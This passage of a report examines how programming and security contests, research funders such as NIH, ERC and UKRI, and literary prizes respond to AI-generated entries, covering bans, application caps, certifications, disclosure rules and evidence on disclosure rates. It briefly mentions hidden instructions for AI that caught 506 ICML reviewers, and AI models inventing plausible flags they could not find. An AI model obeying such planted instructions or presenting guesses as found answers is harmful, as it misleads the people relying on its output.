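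Commenters pointed out many ways this could fail. Honest contestants paste in templates they prepared earlier, and some editors rewrite the whole file on every save. A cheat could type nonsense until the chatbot answers, edit the log or retype the solution by hand. A novelist's file history has much the same weaknesses, but a contest lasts only a few hours, so a convincing fake takes less work. The log also can't detect someone who gets the idea from AI on a phone and then writes the program unaided. soullless accepted this, but argued that the log would still catch people who don't understand the code they submit.

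That is a worthwhile aim, but the label "verified" could do harm because it suggests that somebody has confirmed who solved the problem. The log shows only that the files changed in a plausible way.

### Security contests in 2026

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden pieces of text called flags, which they submit for points. Organisers therefore receive even less material than those of a programming contest. Similarity checks are useless because two teams that solve the same challenge usually submit the same flag.

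RITSEC, a student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, banned teams from having AI solve challenges at its 2026 contest and tried hard to enforce the ban. According to sylvie.fyi (2026), the blog of the organiser in charge of the challenges, teams could ask a chatbot to explain a general technique but couldn't give it the challenge files. They also had to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so a team that submitted several in quick succession couldn't claim to have been saving them up.

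The organiser designed several challenges to take a skilled person 20 to 30 minutes and an AI almost no time. In one, each character of the flag was the remainder after dividing a tower of powers, such as 3<sup>3<sup>3<sup>3</sup></sup></sup>, by 256. That number has about 3.6 trillion digits, too many to write out. But the remainders of successive powers of 3 repeat every 64 steps, so only the exponent's remainder after division by 64 matters. That remainder is 59, and 3<sup>59</sup> divided by 256 also leaves 59. A person needs time to see the trick, and many teams submitted flags for challenges like this suspiciously fast.

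The organisers asked fast teams to explain how they had solved particular challenges, and disqualified no one for speed alone. Honest teams usually answered with enthusiasm and had opinions about the puzzle, while most of the others sent polished, impersonal documents and obviously AI-generated code. This is a better test than interviewing a novelist about a story, because a challenge has a definite solution and whoever set it can ask about any step. Its weakness is that it relies on the organisers to recognise AI-generated answers, which other experts often do poorly.

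Most disqualifications came from invented flags. An AI that can't solve a challenge will often guess a flag that suits the challenge's theme, and a careless team submits the guess. Like a fabricated reference, an invented flag shows that nobody checked the AI's output. The organisers considered this evidence so clear that they disqualified teams without questioning them first, and looked into a case only if someone appealed. A team can avoid being caught this way by reading what the AI wrote, and a stronger AI guesses less often.

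Hidden instructions for AI caught 506 reviewers at ICML, but the organisers decided not to use them in the challenges because they expected any competent AI agent to ignore them.

The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, including 28 of the 36 participating teams from the world's top 50. They looked mainly at the top of the scoreboard, so neither figure is a good estimate of AI use among all the teams. About 20 teams appealed and one succeeded. Some teams had members who had used AI and lied to their teammates about it, and others hadn't read the rules. The low success rate is mildly reassuring about the accuracy of the disqualifications, but the same organisers heard the appeals, and an innocent team might not have appealed.

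The organiser also believed that staff of two AI companies, Anthropic and Z.ai, had run banned teams to test their models. The Z.ai team identified itself when it asked to return. Someone from Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards to prevent a repeat.

The organisers of Brigham Young University's contest expected to ban five to seven of the top 25 teams for cheating. *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams* (2026) reports that they banned the first 21 teams on the scoreboard, and 65 in all, before they had ten teams they considered clean.

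LakeCTF, run from the Swiss university EPFL, banned all AI except machine translation. *The no-LLM policy* answers the question of how LakeCTF will enforce the ban with "We won't." The organisers reason that teams use their own computers and could run an AI model offline. They prefer a total ban because everyone understands it, and they trust players to follow it as they trust them not to share flags. One of the contest's founders told EPFL that the players' reaction was surprisingly positive, but that doesn't show how many complied.

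Players are divided over AI. *CTFs and AI* reports that 80% of respondents to a feedback form from Ph0wn, another 2026 contest, did not resent AI. People who had given up on such contests wouldn't have filled in the form.

### Supervised rooms

Supervision is the only one of these checks that can stop a contestant from getting an idea from AI. Invigilators can keep phones out, block the internet and watch the screens. At the ICPC finals, each team of three shares one computer, which also makes secret use of AI harder.

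Canada had a take-home mathematics test, the Repêchage, that gave students another route to the country's International Mathematical Olympiad team. *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026) reports that one year, for the first time, students needed a perfect score to advance, and that the organisers ended the test over concerns about cheating. Results at supervised tests have hardly changed. Bradford is a student describing what the community has seen, and an easy test could also produce many perfect scores, but the contrast is what one would expect if AI mainly helped unsupervised students.

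Cutting off the internet doesn't stop contestants from running an AI model on their own laptops. Ficek and colleagues' smaller model has 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Compressed to four bits each, they take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a powerful laptop. The laptop couldn't write and compare hundreds of programs in time, as the researchers' system did, but the model still averaged 291 out of 600 on the 2025 IOI with a single attempt per problem. Organisers therefore need to supply the computers or inspect the ones contestants bring.

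The larger difficulty with supervised rooms is cost. According to one commenter, most Codeforces rounds now attract about 30,000 people. With one invigilator for every 30 contestants, a two-hour round would need 1,000 invigilators in cities around the world. Many contestants would have no room within reach and would lose the free access that made online contests attractive.

A common compromise is to hold the qualifying round online and the final in a supervised room. kabir.au's *the ctf scene is dead* argues that hard finals can't rescue security contests, because qualifiers are easier and AI agents can solve them. If cheats take 20 of the 50 places in a final, they may do badly there, but they will already have kept out 20 honest contestants. Organisers could reduce the damage by inviting more people than the final has places for and holding a short supervised round first.

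### Competing without trusting the ratings

Several organisers openly say they can't prevent cheating online. Um_nik writes that there is "no way of completely preventing LLM cheating" in such contests, and that Codeforces doesn't require problems to be too hard for AI. Under MikeMirzayanov's post, someone answering for the organisers says they also can't tell whether a contestant is secretly working with a large team, but they hope most people will follow the rules anyway.

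Um_nik advises honest contestants to trust their own judgement of a problem and pay less attention to how many others have solved it. A commenter in the same discussion welcomes more in-person events, but says the simple solution for Codeforces is "one of attitude", which means caring less about ratings. LakeCTF asks players to come for the fun, and AtCoder says its restrictions are meant to preserve "the joy of thinking through solutions".

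This is sensible advice for people who compete as a hobby, since a cheat can't take away what someone learned from a hard problem. It works less well when a rating decides something. The November round on Codeforces, for example, was open only to people rated 1,900 or higher, so anyone whom cheats had pushed below that line couldn't enter. Some organisers also no longer enjoy running a contest on these terms. *AI kills another coding competition* (Chalk, 2026) reports that the Atari Homebrew Awards, for new games written for old Atari consoles, closed in November 2026 after eight years because of AI.

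## Caps and certifications in grant applications

Specialists have to read grant proposals, so funders can't handle extra submissions as easily as programming contests, which test entries automatically. A surge of competent AI-assisted proposals can therefore harm a grant programme even if every applicant is honest. Funders have responded by limiting applications, asking for declarations about AI and changing how they choose proposals.

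### Cheap text and fixed reading time

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had this problem early. In February 2023 its editor, Neil Clarke, closed it to submissions after hundreds of AI-generated stories arrived within weeks, and he reopened it in March. Most of the stories were bad, so the magazine was unlikely to publish them, but someone still had to open each one, which took time away from stories by people.

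The work of writing a story or a proposal used to limit the number of submissions. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists both among 50 examples of such obstacles. Geraint Rees of University College London says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that with AI agents, "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero". An agent can read a researcher's papers and the funder's criteria, then draft the whole application.

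Suppose 100 researchers each submit one proposal, all equally good, to a panel that has 40 hours of meeting time and money for ten grants. The panel can spend 24 minutes on each proposal, and each researcher has a 10% chance of a grant. One of them then uses AI to write five more proposals of the same quality. With six of the 105 proposals, that researcher's chance of at least one grant rises to about 46%. The others see this and do the same. Everyone's chance is now back to about 10%, but the panel has 600 proposals and only four minutes to judge the quality of each, even though nobody has deceived anyone.

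The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research in the EU, is also receiving more proposals. Its panels used to handle 50 to 150 each, and some now have more than 250, according to *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding* (Leptin, 2026). The ERC has added panel members, but a panel that grows too large stops working as a group, and its meetings last a week. The ERC no longer requires panels to discuss every project in depth, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026).

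### How much of the surge is due to AI

According to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, twelve funders in six countries reported 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022. Most of that growth came in the last year, as applications had risen only 17% by 2024. The increase from 2022 to 2025 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

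Rees and James Wilsdon, who analysed these figures, think AI played a significant part. But they concede that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" how far AI caused the changes, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). They are right to be cautious, because the ERC's figures show that there can be many other causes.

UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026) reports that the ERC's Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, attracted 4,807 proposals in the 2026 call, 22% more than the year before. The next call closed in October 2026 with 7,710 proposals, a further increase of 60%. The ERC expects to fund only 373 of these (4.8%), compared with 8.8% the year before. A smaller budget explains part of the fall, but 373 grants would still have meant a success rate of about 7.8% if the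 number of applications had not risen.

The ERC had also just raised the scheme's eligibility limit from seven to ten years after the doctorate. Daily Baltic mentions two further causes, national budget cuts and American researchers looking abroad for money. Leptin says AI helps people write proposals much faster, but the ERC can't determine how much of the new applications was written by AI.

The ERC's Advanced Grants, which fund established researchers, offer a useful comparison because the new eligibility rule doesn't apply to them. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports 2,534 proposals in 2024 and 3,458 in 2026, a rise of 36%. ERC (2026) figures show that the last year contributed only 3.9%, although AI improved a great deal over that year. AI may well have helped cause the earlier jump, but better AI doesn't automatically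 bring more applications from the same group of people.

About 5% of Marie Curie applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. The preprint *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* calls this "excellence saturation" and notes that it coincided with the spread of language models. The proposals themselves may have improved, or AI may have helped applicants write what reviewers reward. Either way, panels have to choose among many proposals with nearly the same score.

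### The NIH notice of July 2025

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) acted on both the number of grant applications and the use of AI to write them. In a notice dated 30 July 2025, NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit "more than 40 distinct applications" in a single round. It didn't say how many investigators had done this or how it knew they had used AI. Elsewhere in the notice, NIH said only that AI "may have" generated some of the applications.

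The notice set four rules, which took effect with the deadline of 25 September 2025:

- NIH accepts at most six applications a year from any principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count, and so do projects with several leaders.
- It does not regard an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it or any section of it, and will not consider such an application.
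- It uses detection technology to look for AI-generated applications.
- If it detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation. It can meanwhile disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant.

The cap is the easiest of these to enforce, because NIH only has to count applications. It also affects few people. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024.

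Because few applicants submit more than six applications, the cap helps stop a few people from flooding the system but does little when everyone applies a bit more often. Take 1,000 applicants, 13 of whom would submit more than six. If those 13 submitted ten each and the rest averaged 1.5 (an invented figure), the cap would remove 52 of about 1,610 applications, or 3%. If AI let the 13 submit 40 each, the cap would remove 442 of about 2,000, or 22%. But if AI led the other 987 people to average three applications instead of 1.5, the workload would nearly double and hardly any of them would reach the limit.

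The six-application cap hurts some honest applicants. A researcher who leads a large laboratory or co-leads projects with several colleagues can reach it without using AI. Resubmissions also count, so someone who submits three promising proposals and revises each after a first rejection has used all six applications on three ideas. Exempting resubmissions would help, but it would also let applicants submit more for reviewers to read.

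Universities now have to track how many NIH applications each investigator submits. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* explains that NIH counts applications by the round in which its advisory councils consider them, so the "2027" allowance covers deadlines from 25 May 2026 to 7 May 2027. According to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*, an application counts toward the limit once it passes the administrative check before peer review, and it still counts if it is withdrawn after peer review. The University of Washington has a tracker that shows each investigator's total, and its *NIH FAQs* recommend "limited use of AI" in proposals.

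### Certifying that AI did not "substantially develop" a proposal

Investigators at the University of California, San Francisco, must certify that the ideas in an application are their own and that AI did not substantially develop the application or any section of it.

Signing a certification makes people read the rule, and an investigator who lied can't later claim not to have known it, though a signature doesn't verify that anyone complied. Signing also moves much of the risk from the university to the investigator, who has to decide what "substantially developed" means.

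If NIH relies on detectors of AI prose to choose cases, it will tend to enforce a rule about original ideas against people who only had help with sentences. Suppose one applicant has an original idea, gives a chatbot ten pages of notes and lets it write the proposal, while another asks a chatbot for a hypothesis and an experimental plan, then writes every sentence personally. A detector would flag only the first application, but the second should trouble NIH more, because its stated concern is with original ideas.

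In May 2026, NIH issued reminders with the Office of Research Integrity, the federal body that oversees misconduct cases. NIH (2026) said researchers may use AI to edit or polish text if their institution, journal or funder allows it, but that using AI to generate an entire application that may contain false or copied information could count as misconduct. Much between these two cases is still unclear, as the reminders set no limit on the percentage of AI-generated text and give no test for deciding whose idea something was.

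According to the same reminders, NIH has "occasionally observed challenges" with AI tools, but they don't describe a rejected application, a cancelled grant or any other penalty. The Office of Research Integrity is still preparing guidance on appropriate use. Researchers who sign a certification would learn a lot from a few anonymised examples of applications that NIH accepted and refused.

NIH allows limited AI assistance, which can also trigger a detector. Drafts and an interview about the science would therefore be better evidence than a flag, especially before a penalty as severe as ending a grant that pays salaries.

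### AI text and success

The best study of AI text in proposals is *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026). It covers confidential proposals to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), including rejected ones, that two large American research universities provided. It also covers the published summaries of everything the two agencies funded.

They learned typical human wording from summaries of grants that started in 2021, and typical AI wording by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the same summaries. For each later summary, they estimated what share of the sentences AI had modified. The estimates rose sharply from 2023 and formed two groups, one near zero and the other around 10% to 15%. Few grant recipients seem to have used a chatbot for the whole summary. But newer models write differently from GPT-3.5, so the method may miss some of their text.

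Qian and colleagues then compared proposals by the same investigator, which controls for lasting differences in talent or style between investigators. At NIH, proposals with a high level of AI text (the 75th percentile) were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with a low level (the 25th percentile). They found no significant link at NSF.

This doesn't show that AI text wins grants, because investigators may take more care over their most promising proposals, including by polishing them with AI. The data also come from only two universities, and the proposals almost certainly predate NIH's ban. Still, the result gives no sign that NIH's reviewers marked AI-assisted proposals down, which they might have done if they had noticed the AI use and disliked it.

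Qian and colleagues also used software to measure how closely each summary resembled what the agency had funded the year before. Summaries with more AI text were less distinctive, by about five percentile points among NSF awards and four among NIH awards. Having AI reword old summaries hardly changed their distinctiveness, so chatbot style alone doesn't explain the difference. People who use AI may be proposing safer projects, or they may be more inclined to use AI when a project is safe.

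NIH grants with more AI text led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but not to significantly more highly cited ones. It is too early to judge the research, but this finding doesn't support the idea that these applicants wrote good proposals and then couldn't do the work.

### Declaring AI use in Britain

British funders regulate what applicants disclose more than how much AI they use. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, and Wellcome, a medical research charity, distinguish substantive from minimal AI use. Substantive use includes generating hypotheses, comparing literature, analysing data and writing an abstract. Applicants don't have to disclose minimal use, such as translation, improving the English and cutting the word count.

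| | NIH | UKRI | Wellcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text AI may not write | Applications or sections "substantially developed by AI" | Applications or sections generated "without human involvement" | Same as UKRI |
| Declaring substantive use | Advises applicants to describe it | Expects it | Requires it |
| Effect of declared use on the decision | NIH won't consider the application if the use was too great | None | None |

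The British ban is much narrower than NIH's. It mainly covers agents that write and submit proposals by themselves. Anyone who types a detailed prompt and corrects the result has been involved in the application, so it could comply even if it is AI-generated by this report's definition.

UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* also tells reviewers not to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. This is a good rule, given how often experts guess wrong. UKRI therefore depends on honest declarations and on somebody making a formal allegation of misconduct. If UKRI upholds an allegation, it can reject the application, remove the person from a project or bar them indefinitely from applying.

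Applicants have little to fear from declaring AI use honestly, but also little to gain. Wellcome says in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* that it collects the answers only for monitoring. *Navigating AI in funding* (2026), from DORA, an organisation that promotes better research assessment, reports that members of an international funders' group said AI features in everyday software such as Microsoft Office make disclosure harder to define.

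The exemption for translation answers one of the strongest objections to bans. A Brazilian biologist might draft a proposal in Portuguese and have AI translate it, so all the ideas would be the biologist's even though AI wrote the English. British funders accept this, and the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, which seven organisations revised in June 2026, lists translation first among acceptable uses. The proposal should probably pass under NIH's rule too, since the ideas are original, but a detector might flag it, and a cautious applicant might be afraid to sign the certification. Signs of AI writing are about twice as common in biomedical papers from countries where English isn't the main language, so a strict reading of NIH's rule would burden researchers in those countries most.

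Rees and Wilsdon call bans on AI in applications "impossible to enforce". That seems right for AI-assisted ideas, which leave no trace in the prose. Bans are easier to enforce in the crudest cases, such as dozens of applications from one person or a proposal full of fabricated references, because NIH can act on these without deciding how much AI use is too much.

### Fewer proposals, or a different way to choose

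On 16 April 2026 the ERC announced that, to reduce demand, it would add a year to each of its existing temporary bans on reapplying after a proposal scores badly. It did not mention AI. Leptin wrote that asking researchers to think carefully about when to apply had had limited effect.

More than 1,000 researchers signed a letter against the ERC's longer bans on resubmission. They argued that the bans would hurt people early in their careers and "discourage bold ideas in favour of 'safe' proposals" (Times Higher Education, *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule*, 2026). The rule was also retroactive, since people who had applied in 2024 or 2025 couldn't have known that a failed application would bar them in 2027. On 29 April the ERC dropped the longer bans for individual grants and kept wider restrictions only for team grants. It left the rules for 2028 open (ERC,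 2026).

Bans based on earlier scores are better than a simple cap at removing the proposals most likely to fail again. But whether such a ban is fair depends on how accurate the score is. If an overloaded panel misjudges a good proposal, the researcher loses several years instead of one.

The signatories' main alternative was a two-step process with shorter proposals at the first step, according to Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures*. Short proposals are faster to read but also faster to write, so they may attract more applications unless the funder also limits their number.

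Interviews test whether applicants understand their projects well enough to defend them, and AI can't easily supply that understanding. The ERC interviews the applicants it shortlists, and UKRI forbids the use of AI during interviews. But interviews take a lot of time, so funders hold them late in the process, when they can't help an applicant who has already lost a place on the shortlist to a weaker but better-polished proposal. Contests that hold a supervised final after an online qualifier have the same problem.

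In a partial lottery, a panel funds the clearly outstanding proposals, rejects the weak ones and draws lots among the rest. This is more honest than treating a half-point difference in score as meaningful, and it saves hours of argument. But each extra proposal gives an applicant another chance in the draw, so the funder needs a strict limit on applications, probably one per person.

UKRI has also tested having applicants review one another's proposals. If every applicant has to write five reviews, the number of reviews grows with the number of applications. The pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by between 53% and 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026), and UKRI plans to expand the method. Faster decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, though, and applicants have some reason to mark down their rivals. They may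 also leave the reviewing to a chatbot, as many authors did when ICML made them review in return for submitting papers.

Funders could also use AI to screen applications first, but applicants may object strongly, as they did with CRANE, a British cybersecurity programme. *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, September 2026) reported that AI had rejected half of CRANE's applications before any person read them. CRANE soon promised to reassess all the rejected applications, according to *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

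Rees and Wilsdon want funders to rely less on the written proposal and more on the applicant's team and past research, with AI helping to compare candidates. Finished work is much harder to fake than a plan, but young researchers have had little time to produce any. Rees and Wilsdon accept that such a system could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded.

In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) imagine two researchers. One wants to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers, but has no dataset or partner. The other proposes to study a widely used English system and already has preliminary results. A panel can reasonably call the second project more feasible each time, but if panels always choose that way, nobody will collect the data that would make the first project feasible.

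## Allowing AI work if it is disclosed

British research funders let applicants use AI as long as they declare the more substantial uses, and a few literary prizes have similar rules. If AI is allowed, organisers don't have to decide whether a suspicious story breaks a ban, and writers who used it can say so without being disqualified. But organisers still depend on entrants to tell the truth.

里見 (2025), a judge of a Kanazawa University prize for young writers, wrote in *小説部門：講評* that very few literary prizes expressly permitted AI. 里見 regarded AI entries elsewhere as a "grey zone" and admitted that judges had to assume good faith because they couldn't detect every kind of cheating.

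### The Hoshi award

The Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi award, a Japanese prize for very short science fiction, has accepted work by "non-humans (artificial intelligence and so on)" since it began in 2013. Nikkei, the newspaper company that runs it, required such entrants to have a guardian or agent whom the organisers could contact. Few such entries came in at first. According to Dentsu-ho, a Nikkei executive said at the 2018 ceremony that AI had written seven of that year's entries and that none had reached the final selection.

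After chatbots became popular, the organisers introduced rules for people who had used AI, starting with the award's 11th round. Kamome Ashizawa, an earlier winner, drafted them. Marina Hoshi, the writer's daughter and a founder of the award, believes they were the first such rules in the world, according to Nikkei's *第14回 日経「星新一賞」公式ウェブサイト* (2026). Ashizawa had once made 101 stories with AI in three weeks. According to Yu, Ashizawa wrote most of the one that won a prize, while AI generated most of the other hundred.

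Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026) announced the results of the 13th Hoshi Shinichi Award in February. The organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries as partly AI-created, up from 93 of 1,657 the year before. AI entries made up 398 of the 450-entry increase, and the number of other entries hardly changed.

An organiser who doesn't ask about AI can only guess at such figures. Hayakawa Publishing received 1,012 entries for its 2026 science fiction contest, up from around 400 in earlier years. An official estimated that at least two or three in ten involved AI but couldn't confirm it, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Drives Entry Surge, Doubling Submission Volumes and Ballooning Screening Costs*. If the share was only two or three in ten, AI entries account for just a third to a half of the increase.

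Three of the four winners in the Hoshi award's general division had used AI, including the grand prize winner. If AI entries had been no more likely to win than the others, the chance of at least three AI entries among the four winners would have been about 4%. The chance is somewhat higher if few children used AI, because AI entries would then make up more of the general division. Perhaps AI improved the stories, or perhaps good writers were more willing to try it or to admit it, but four winners are too few to tell.

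The three winners used AI in very different ways. Yu reports that Shamizui, who won the grand prize with "Genome Tower", had apparently used AI only to invent the name of a fictional disease. En Shijima said that working with AI on "Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd." felt more like "choosing" than "writing". Rino Takinouchi started "Erinnerung" with material from ChatGPT, then corrected its confused pronouns, dated phrases and broken logic, changed the title and the ending, and added the parts about gene editing.

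A story with one AI-invented name and a story that began as ChatGPT's prose both count towards the 491, so the figure measures how many entries acknowledged some AI use and gives little indication of how many stories were AI-generated. The category had also caused confusion a year earlier. The organisers classed a 2025 winner, "The Last Painter", as AI-assisted without explaining how AI was used, but a fellow finalist recalled that its author, Toh Katagiri, had reported writing every sentence personally. Both accounts could be true if Katagiri used AI for ideas.

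On 30 November 2026 the organisers announced that the award would end with its 14th round, which had attracted 2,725 entries. They said it had largely fulfilled its original purpose of spreading the appeal of science fiction. Nozomi Ohmori, a former preliminary judge, suspected the rise in AI entries was one reason, according to TechnoEdge's *日経「星新一賞」が第14回で終了へ、AI作品も受け付けた理系文学賞に幕* (2026). The organisers haven't confirmed this, but it is plausible because disclosure doesn't reduce the amount of reading. Asia Business Daily reports that outside readers for Japanese new-writer prizes typically cost several thousand yen per entry. The Hoshi award had already limited each person to one entry in its 13th round.

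### Contests without a clear rule

The Japanese publisher AlphaPolis didn't exclude AI-generated work from its 2025 fantasy contest. A web novel about an office worker whose magical skill is tidying up won both the grand prize and the readers' prize. Its author said AI had made a large majority of it. On 18 November AlphaPolis changed its guidelines to exclude AI-generated work, then cancelled the planned book and manga because the novel didn't meet the new rules, according to Zotomayor in *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize*.

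The novel was still on the publisher's site, marked as a winner, when Zotomayor wrote. AlphaPolis may have had good commercial reasons to cancel, since rights in AI-generated text are uncertain and the amount of AI work on its site was growing fast. But it applied the new rule to someone who had won under the old one. The author took the cancellation well, calling it a chance to become "freer and newer". Other writers could reasonably conclude that they should not disclose their use of AI.

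After winning the Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, Rie Kudan said that about 5% of *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* came directly from generative AI, as AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel* reported. That would be about seven of the book's 143 pages, but she later put the figure at about one page. She had used ChatGPT's output for the replies of an AI character, which is an easy use to defend, and she kept the prize. Her two estimates differ by a factor of seven even though she was being open, so a form that asks writers for a percentage will probably produce unreliable answers.

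Fu Changyi, a judge in the 2023 Jiangsu science fiction contest, encouraged Shen Yang to enter and didn't tell the other judges that Shen had used AI, because he wanted to see how they would judge the text. Shen had produced a draft of more than 40,000 characters in about three hours with 66 prompts, and entered an excerpt of nearly 6,000, according to Language Log's *AI wins literary prize?* (2023). Twenty of the nearly 200 entries won higher prizes than Shen's.

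The contest's rules didn't ban AI, and at least one judge easily recognised the prose as machine-made, according to Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024). Under those rules, suspecting AI was no reason to reject the story, so the case is a weaker test of whether judges can enforce a ban than it first appears.

Fu's association included a separate track for AI-assisted science fiction in its 2026 contest. The track was open only to adults and attracted just over 100 valid entries. Entrants had to submit a report on how they had used AI, and compliance with the AI rules counted for 10 of the 100 points. The judges eliminated stories that were hollow and formulaic and that they strongly suspected were entirely AI-generated, according to the *Yangtse Evening Post*'s *五十多篇AI辅助创作的科幻小说获奖了* (2026). The winner of the track had worked out the plot, characters and emotions alone,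 then used AI to sift ideas for the setting and check the story's logic.

Fu admits that no technical check is perfect and says the contest relies mainly on honesty. The association plans to give the next report separate entries for the idea, outline, first draft, polishing and proofreading. That should work better than a percentage, because writers are more likely to remember whether they used AI for an outline than how many of their sentences it wrote. Since 2024, a school science prize run by the University of Tsukuba has asked entrants to state where and how they used AI.

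Other contests also have ways to check what entrants disclose. A Japanese contest for stories about life on the Moon allows AI but tells entrants to keep records of how they used it, and may disqualify those who can't produce or adequately explain them, according to VG+'s *月の暮らしコンテスト* (2026). The arts award described in UAEU's *Originality and Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence Use* requires disclosure at every stage, and its judges can ask questions and reject work that relies substantially on AI output without a clear creative contribution from the applicant. A saved chat is good evidence of how an entrant used AI, but it doesn't show whether they left out another chat.

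### Declared and detected use

The best evidence on whether people disclose AI use comes from scientific publishing, where many journals require disclosure and researchers can compare declarations with estimates of actual use. The American Association for Cancer Research ran a detector over manuscripts submitted to its journals and found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024. Nature reported in September 2025 that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the association required them to.

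He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, found a much lower disclosure rate in published papers. About 70% of the 5,114 journals they studied had an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. They searched the full text of roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 (0.1%) explicitly disclosed AI use. AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

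Even if only 10% of those papers contained AI text, a low estimate by current standards, one in 100 of the papers with AI text disclosed it. If the share was 77%, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers in 2025, about one in 770 did. These comparisons are rough because the papers come from different fields and years. They also make authors look less honest than they are. Many publishers exempt language editing from disclosure, and it probably accounts for much of the AI text. Some authors may also have declared their AI use on a submission form that readers never see.

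The same pattern appears outside science. The 2025 study of American newspapers estimated that about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated. Its researchers read 100 of the articles that the detector had flagged and found that only five disclosed AI use.

Nikkei gives no comparable estimate of AI use among the 1,616 Hoshi entries that it didn't count as partly AI-created. The rise from 93 to 491 could therefore reflect more AI use, more honesty or both. But nearly a quarter of entrants acknowledged AI use when the rules plainly allowed it, a far higher share than among researchers who publish papers. Entrants also had to report AI use in only one short story, which they had probably written recently.

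### Reasons to stay silent

An obvious reason not to disclose AI use is that people think less of work once they know AI was involved. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2025) reports 16 experiments in which more than 27,000 participants rated creative writing with or without being told that AI had helped produce it. Disclosure lowered the ratings by about 6% on average. The penalty persisted across different kinds of writing, and the researchers' attempts to reduce it mostly failed.

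Even a penalty of that size matters a great deal when prizes go only to the very best entries. Suppose a contest rewards the top 1% and its scores follow a normal distribution. If disclosure lowers an average entrant's expected score by a fifth of a standard deviation, the chance of a prize falls from 1% to about 0.6%. Professional judges may be less biased than the participants in these experiments, or more biased if they dislike AI on principle.

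Disclosure can also reduce trust. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in 13 experiments that people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't mention it. They trusted people least when someone else exposed the AI use. Disclosure is therefore the safer choice only for someone who expects to be caught.

Let *V* be the value of a prize to a writer, *L* the loss from being exposed after winning it and *e* the chance of exposure. If disclosure would cut the writer's chance of winning by a share *δ*, the writer is better off staying silent whenever *e* is less than *δV*/*L*. For example, if disclosure halves the chance of winning and the loss from exposure is three times the value of the prize, a purely selfish writer will stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above one in six. Most writers aren't purely selfish, but organisers still shouldn't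 needlessly disadvantage those who disclose.

Many people may also be unsure what they have to disclose. The STM Association's guidelines exempt some uses of AI but not others. A scientist whose word processor rewrites a sentence may not think of this as using AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for 20 titles and rejects them all could reasonably say that they used AI or that they didn't. Journals could reduce this confusion with a short list of boxes to tick, including one for authors who used no AI.

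Where AI work is banned, admitting to it in a declaration can mean losing the prize or the grant. Authors considered for the Caine Prize must vouch that AI didn't generate their stories, and NIH applicants at some universities certify that AI didn't substantially develop their applications. Entrants for the Hoshi award could acknowledge AI use and still win, so they had much less to lose by answering honestly.

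The Nebula Awards, which American science fiction writers vote on, show how hard a disclosure rule is to defend. In December 2025 their organisers announced that nominees who had used language models would have to disclose it, so that voters could take it into account. After protests they banned such work altogether and said the first version of the rules "didn't reflect our current policy and deeply held beliefs and values", according to Gizmodo's *Nebula Awards Yelled at Until They Completely Ban Use of AI*. The members are entitled to want a prize for human work, but the ban gives a writer who used AI for something trivial a stronger reason to hide it.

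Organisers who want honest answers about AI use should probably keep them from the judges until the scoring is over, as the Santa Barbara contest did. Disclosure then can't lower a score, and the organisers still learn how many entrants used AI. This doesn't suit a contest whose judges are supposed to consider how the work was made, but such a contest should at least say in advance how heavily AI use will count against an entry. The Jiangsu contest's ten points are a start, although they apply only in the AI track, and someone who enters the ordinary track without mentioning AI avoids the report.

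Some writers make the disclosure part of the work. Yu reports that Yana Vagner's "30–70", which won Russia's Kataev prize in 2025, opens with her prompt and the AI's response. Luke Stoffel disclosed in both his memoir and his award submission that he had used ChatGPT for grammar and structure, and won a silver medal from an American publishers' association in 2026. Writers can therefore disclose AI use and still win, though a list of winners doesn't show how many others disclosed it and lost.

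### Naming AI as an author

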